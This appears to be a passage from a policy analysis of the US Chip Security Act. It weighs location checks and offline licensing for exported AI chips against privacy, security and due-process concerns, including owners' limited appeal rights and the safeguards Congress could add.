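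A smuggler could use a week's grace period to sell the chips and close the shell company, so BIS could reasonably shorten it for a new reseller or where there is evidence of tampering. Slow replies, which widen the circle of a chip's possible locations, need more care. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat an unusually wide circle as a warning, but an honest owner's congested network would also produce one.

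The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act mentions a "reasonable time" for repairs but doesn't set a number of days or an acceptable error rate. It also doesn't settle who must report. The House Rules Committee text leaves that to the rulemaking, in which the Secretary must ask the public which categories of people should have to report.

With offline licensing, the same 100 errors would stop 100 chips. If each took three days to restore, about 300 of the million would be out of action at any time, which is annoying but tolerable. A failure at the licence issuer would be much worse. If licences last 90 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, about 11,000 run out each day, so a three-day outage would stop about 33,000 chips. Letting owners renew a month early would mostly solve this, and a smuggled chip would still stop when its current licence ran out.

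### Who would see the records

A location check reveals little by itself. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and notes that operators already monitor each chip's temperature and power use. That monitoring is more intrusive than the proposed check, because power use can reveal when a company is training a model.

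The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion. That describes an earlier version of the bill, but the June text would allow the government to keep a central record of every exported chip. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that record.

The June text protects such records by applying section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the confidentiality rule that already covers licence applications. The public could not obtain them unless the Secretary decided that releasing them was in the national interest. According to U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, officials must pass relevant information to other enforcement agencies and may share it with the rest of the government case by case. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also demand it, and the full committee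 can vote to disclose it.

Intelligence agencies could probably see the records too. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that, under an older version of the law, the Commerce Department could give them much of this kind of information without first finding that doing so served the national interest. This may be a minor worry for an American company, but it is close to the original fear for a Malaysian one. The rule covers only what the government discloses, so contracts would have to control what Nvidia or a private auditor does with its own copies.

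### Is a required check a backdoor?

Nvidia argues that a control which lets an outsider disable a chip is a weakness that hackers will eventually find. It cites Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that governments and companies hurried to fix after researchers found them. Nvidia also points out that its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous.

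This is a weak argument against location checks. An attacker who took over a landmark server would learn roughly how far away the chip was, but could not use the check to read the chip's data or stop it working. The June text also leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, probably including those in most scanners and radars.

The Action Fund overstates its case, though. It quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's sentence. A check that export law requires is not optional. The Action Fund also says that a software update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, which is true, but it could introduce software ones. Firmware is among the most sensitive code on a chip, and a bug in the new code might give an attacker access to much more than a distance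 measurement. Nvidia takes that risk with every firmware update, so the risk calls for careful testing but is not much of a reason to reject the feature.

Nvidia's argument is much stronger against offline licensing. Supporters could fairly reply that the buyer knows about the licence before paying and that it gives the issuer no access to the chip's data. They could also point out that owners can remotely disable stolen iPhones, but a government or company, rather than the chip's owner, would control the licence.

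Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could sign licences for smuggled chips. The thief could also harm honest owners, because each chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than the last one it accepted. If the thief got a chip to accept a false licence with the highest possible number, the chip would reject every genuine licence after that.

### The Clipper chip

Critics cite the 1993 Clipper chip as a warning. It encrypted telephone calls using a method that the National Security Agency kept secret. Each call carried an extra block of data that officials with both halves of the chip's key could use to decrypt the conversation.

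Nvidia says that flaws in Clipper could have let malicious parties tamper with it. The best-known flaw let users encrypt calls that officials could not unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the extra block. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average (2<sup>16</sup>) and less than an hour. Clipper therefore would not have stopped a competent criminal, and it lost the government a good deal of trust.

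The Action Fund replies that Clipper existed to read private messages, while a location check cannot read anything. This is correct, and it is the most important difference. Its other reply, that companies would control the whole process, is weaker now because the June text would let the Secretary verify locations in any appropriate manner. Clipper was also voluntary, so private buyers could ignore it, whereas an operator in Johor that wants H100s could not ignore an export rule.

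The precedent is closer for offline licensing, because in both designs a few secrets outside the owner's control affect every device. The harm differs, since a licence issuer can stop a chip but not read its data. Abuse would also be harder to hide, because an operator notices at once when its chips stop, whereas a caller might never learn of a wiretap. The operator would still need a way to get the chips running again.

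### From where a chip is to what it does

In March 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, objected that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of requiring "workload verification methods". Its representative Mike Flynn argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even hinting at reports on customers' computing would drive away friendly governments and companies. He predicted that Chinese suppliers would advertise their chips as tracking-free. Flynn wanted Congress to give BIS more money and staff instead.

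The June text does not contain the phrase. ITI's alternative has its own privacy drawback, because an inspector walking through a data centre sees more than a landmark server can detect.

But the June text could still lead to requirements that go well beyond location. When the Secretary assesses stronger mechanisms in later years, the assessment must cover methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and the Secretary could then require the ones that seemed appropriate. The Secretary would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. That would help protect chip owners, but it wouldn't prohibit any mechanism.

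BIS would face pressure to expand the checks. In November 2026, it began regulating which customers may rent chips abroad, a rule that location checks cannot enforce. If it already had a working connection to every exported chip, it would be tempted to ask for more than location. The Secretary could also add countries to the list of destinations of concern, so a check that Malaysia accepted to keep chips out of China could later be used against Malaysia.

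Nvidia disputes that chip diversion justifies new controls. In October it told MIT Technology Review that authorities and journalists had found only "insignificant" diversion, tiny compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. But the known cases are a poor measure of the total, and better location data would help settle the question.

Offline licensing makes it easier for officials to expand their demands because the owner has to come back for every renewal. An official could refuse to renew until the operator handed over its customer list. A licence that runs down with use might also leak information, because its renewal dates show how busy each chip has been. A licence that expires on a fixed date does not have this problem.

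### What an owner could contest

Suppose the software wrongly shows that 200 of the Johor chips are in China, and BIS acts on the result. People can usually challenge an American agency's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts overturn those that are arbitrary or lack evidence. But Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the APA, and the June text would extend the exemption to the chip security rules.

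The company's options would therefore depend on what BIS had done.

| BIS's action | What the owner can do | Does this stop the action in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an export licence | Appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS | Only if the Under Secretary agrees |
| Issues a temporary denial order | Appeal to an administrative law judge, with a final decision by the Under Secretary | No |
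| Seeks a civil fine | Contest it at a formal hearing | Yes, since the hearing comes first |
| Adds the company to the Entity List | Ask BIS to remove it | No |
| Writes a bad rule | Ask BIS to change it | No |

The first route is an appeal, open to anyone whom a decision directly harms. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, the owner has 45 days to appeal in writing to the Under Secretary, who heads the bureau that made the decision. The owner may ask for an informal hearing, normally in Washington, but the Under Secretary can refuse. The Under Secretary must decide the appeal within a "reasonable time", with no fixed deadline, and give reasons.

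A temporary denial order cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days, and BIS can obtain one without a hearing and renew it. Appeals are at least quick. Under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, the judge has ten working days to make a recommendation and the Under Secretary has five more to decide. The company can argue only that BIS has not shown the order to be necessary to prevent an imminent violation. Alexey Sumchenko, a Hong Kong-based trader accused of sending aircraft parts to Russia, appealed in 2024 and lost, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Denies Temporary Denial Order Appeal Involving Alleged Russia Export Violations* (2024) reported.

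Even three weeks would be too slow for offline licensing. If 2,000 chips that rent for, say, $2 an hour each stood idle that long, the operator would lose about $2 million before it got an answer.

Owners are best protected against fines, for which the U.S. Code requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing on the record. The maximum fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a transaction of 200 chips worth $10 million in total could lead to a fine of $20 million. BIS's regulations mention later review by a federal district court "as authorized by law", which leaves open how much a court could reconsider.

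The Entity List is the harshest of these measures for a foreign company. Moloney (2025) argues that listings often lack transparency, involve long delays and get little review in court. One example of the limited review is the case of Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department listed it in 2020 for using forced labour, and the company denied the accusation and sued. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company could not challenge the listing under the APA. It could win only by showing, among other things, that the department had plainly broken a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and refused to suspend the listing.

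A routine factual mistake does not meet that test. The Johor company might have excellent evidence that its chips never moved and still have no case. The judges also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations would meet the test, so a promise by BIS to ignore brief outages might not help in court.

American owners are not much better off. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged rules on files for 3D-printed guns. The court held, with one judge dissenting, that Congress had in effect barred courts from reviewing the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act. An American company could still bring a constitutional claim, for example that the government had taken its property without due process. Foreign companies generally need property or a substantial presence in the United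 States to bring one.

These cases make the wording on kill switches more important. The June text says only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require one. A court would probably not treat that as a clear and mandatory limit. Saying that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch would protect chip owners much better.

This gap in court review dates from 1949, when Congress created the exemption, partly because it thought export controls were a temporary extension of wartime measures. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, called for the exemption to be repealed. ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991) argued that the APA already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, and that judges could check facts and law without running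 foreign policy. It recommended that one specialised appeals court hear these cases, and that any company whose licence the department had suspended because of the company's conduct get a prompt formal hearing. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

### Which safeguards would work

| Safeguard | In the June 2026 text | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the statute | Partial | Unapproved uses |
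| Independent technical review | Consultation with experts only | False alarms and disablement by thieves |
| Public reporting | Reports to Congress, with no required error counts | False alarms and unapproved uses |
| Expiry date | None | Unapproved uses |
| Appeals body | None | False alarms and wrongful disablement |

Limits in the statute should come first, because courts are more likely to enforce them than BIS's promises. Congress could say that officials may use location results only to detect diversion, and that the section 1762 exemption does not apply to that limit. A later Congress could still repeal the limit, but it would have to do so openly.

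Independent reviewers could measure the error rate before BIS relied on the system. This would not take long. If the true rate of false failures were 0.01%, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 checks would be:

0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 5%

Thirty thousand clean checks would therefore be good evidence that the rate was lower. The Johor site could supply that many in 15 days. However, reviewers should spread the test over many sites, because one data centre may have a good network. For offline licensing, reviewers would also have to approve each firmware update, perhaps by holding one of the signing keys.

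Public reporting is the least expensive safeguard. BIS could publish the number of checks, failures and confirmed diversions in each country, and how often other agencies requested the data. Country totals would reveal little about any one company. The June text requires reports on stronger mechanisms only until five years after enactment, although the basic requirement would continue.

Expiry dates have a poor record in export control. When the export control law expired in September 1990, the president kept the controls going by executive order under emergency powers. An expiry date would work better if the statute also barred officials from continuing the programme under another law. With offline licensing, every chip would stop if the legal authority lapsed and nobody could sign renewals, so owners should receive a permanent licence in advance that takes effect if the programme ends.

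For location checks, an appeals body could be fairly modest. The Secretary can already borrow administrative law judges from other agencies, and appeals against temporary denial orders go to a Coast Guard office in Baltimore. A judge with a technical adviser could review the timing records, as long as BIS could not overrule the judge's decision.

Offline licensing needs a stronger appeals process before anyone switches it on. The appeals body would have to respond within days and be able to order a temporary licence to keep the chips working during an appeal. To stop smugglers from using appeals to buy time, it could require the owner to let an inspector see the chips before it orders the licence, which an honest operator could do the same day.
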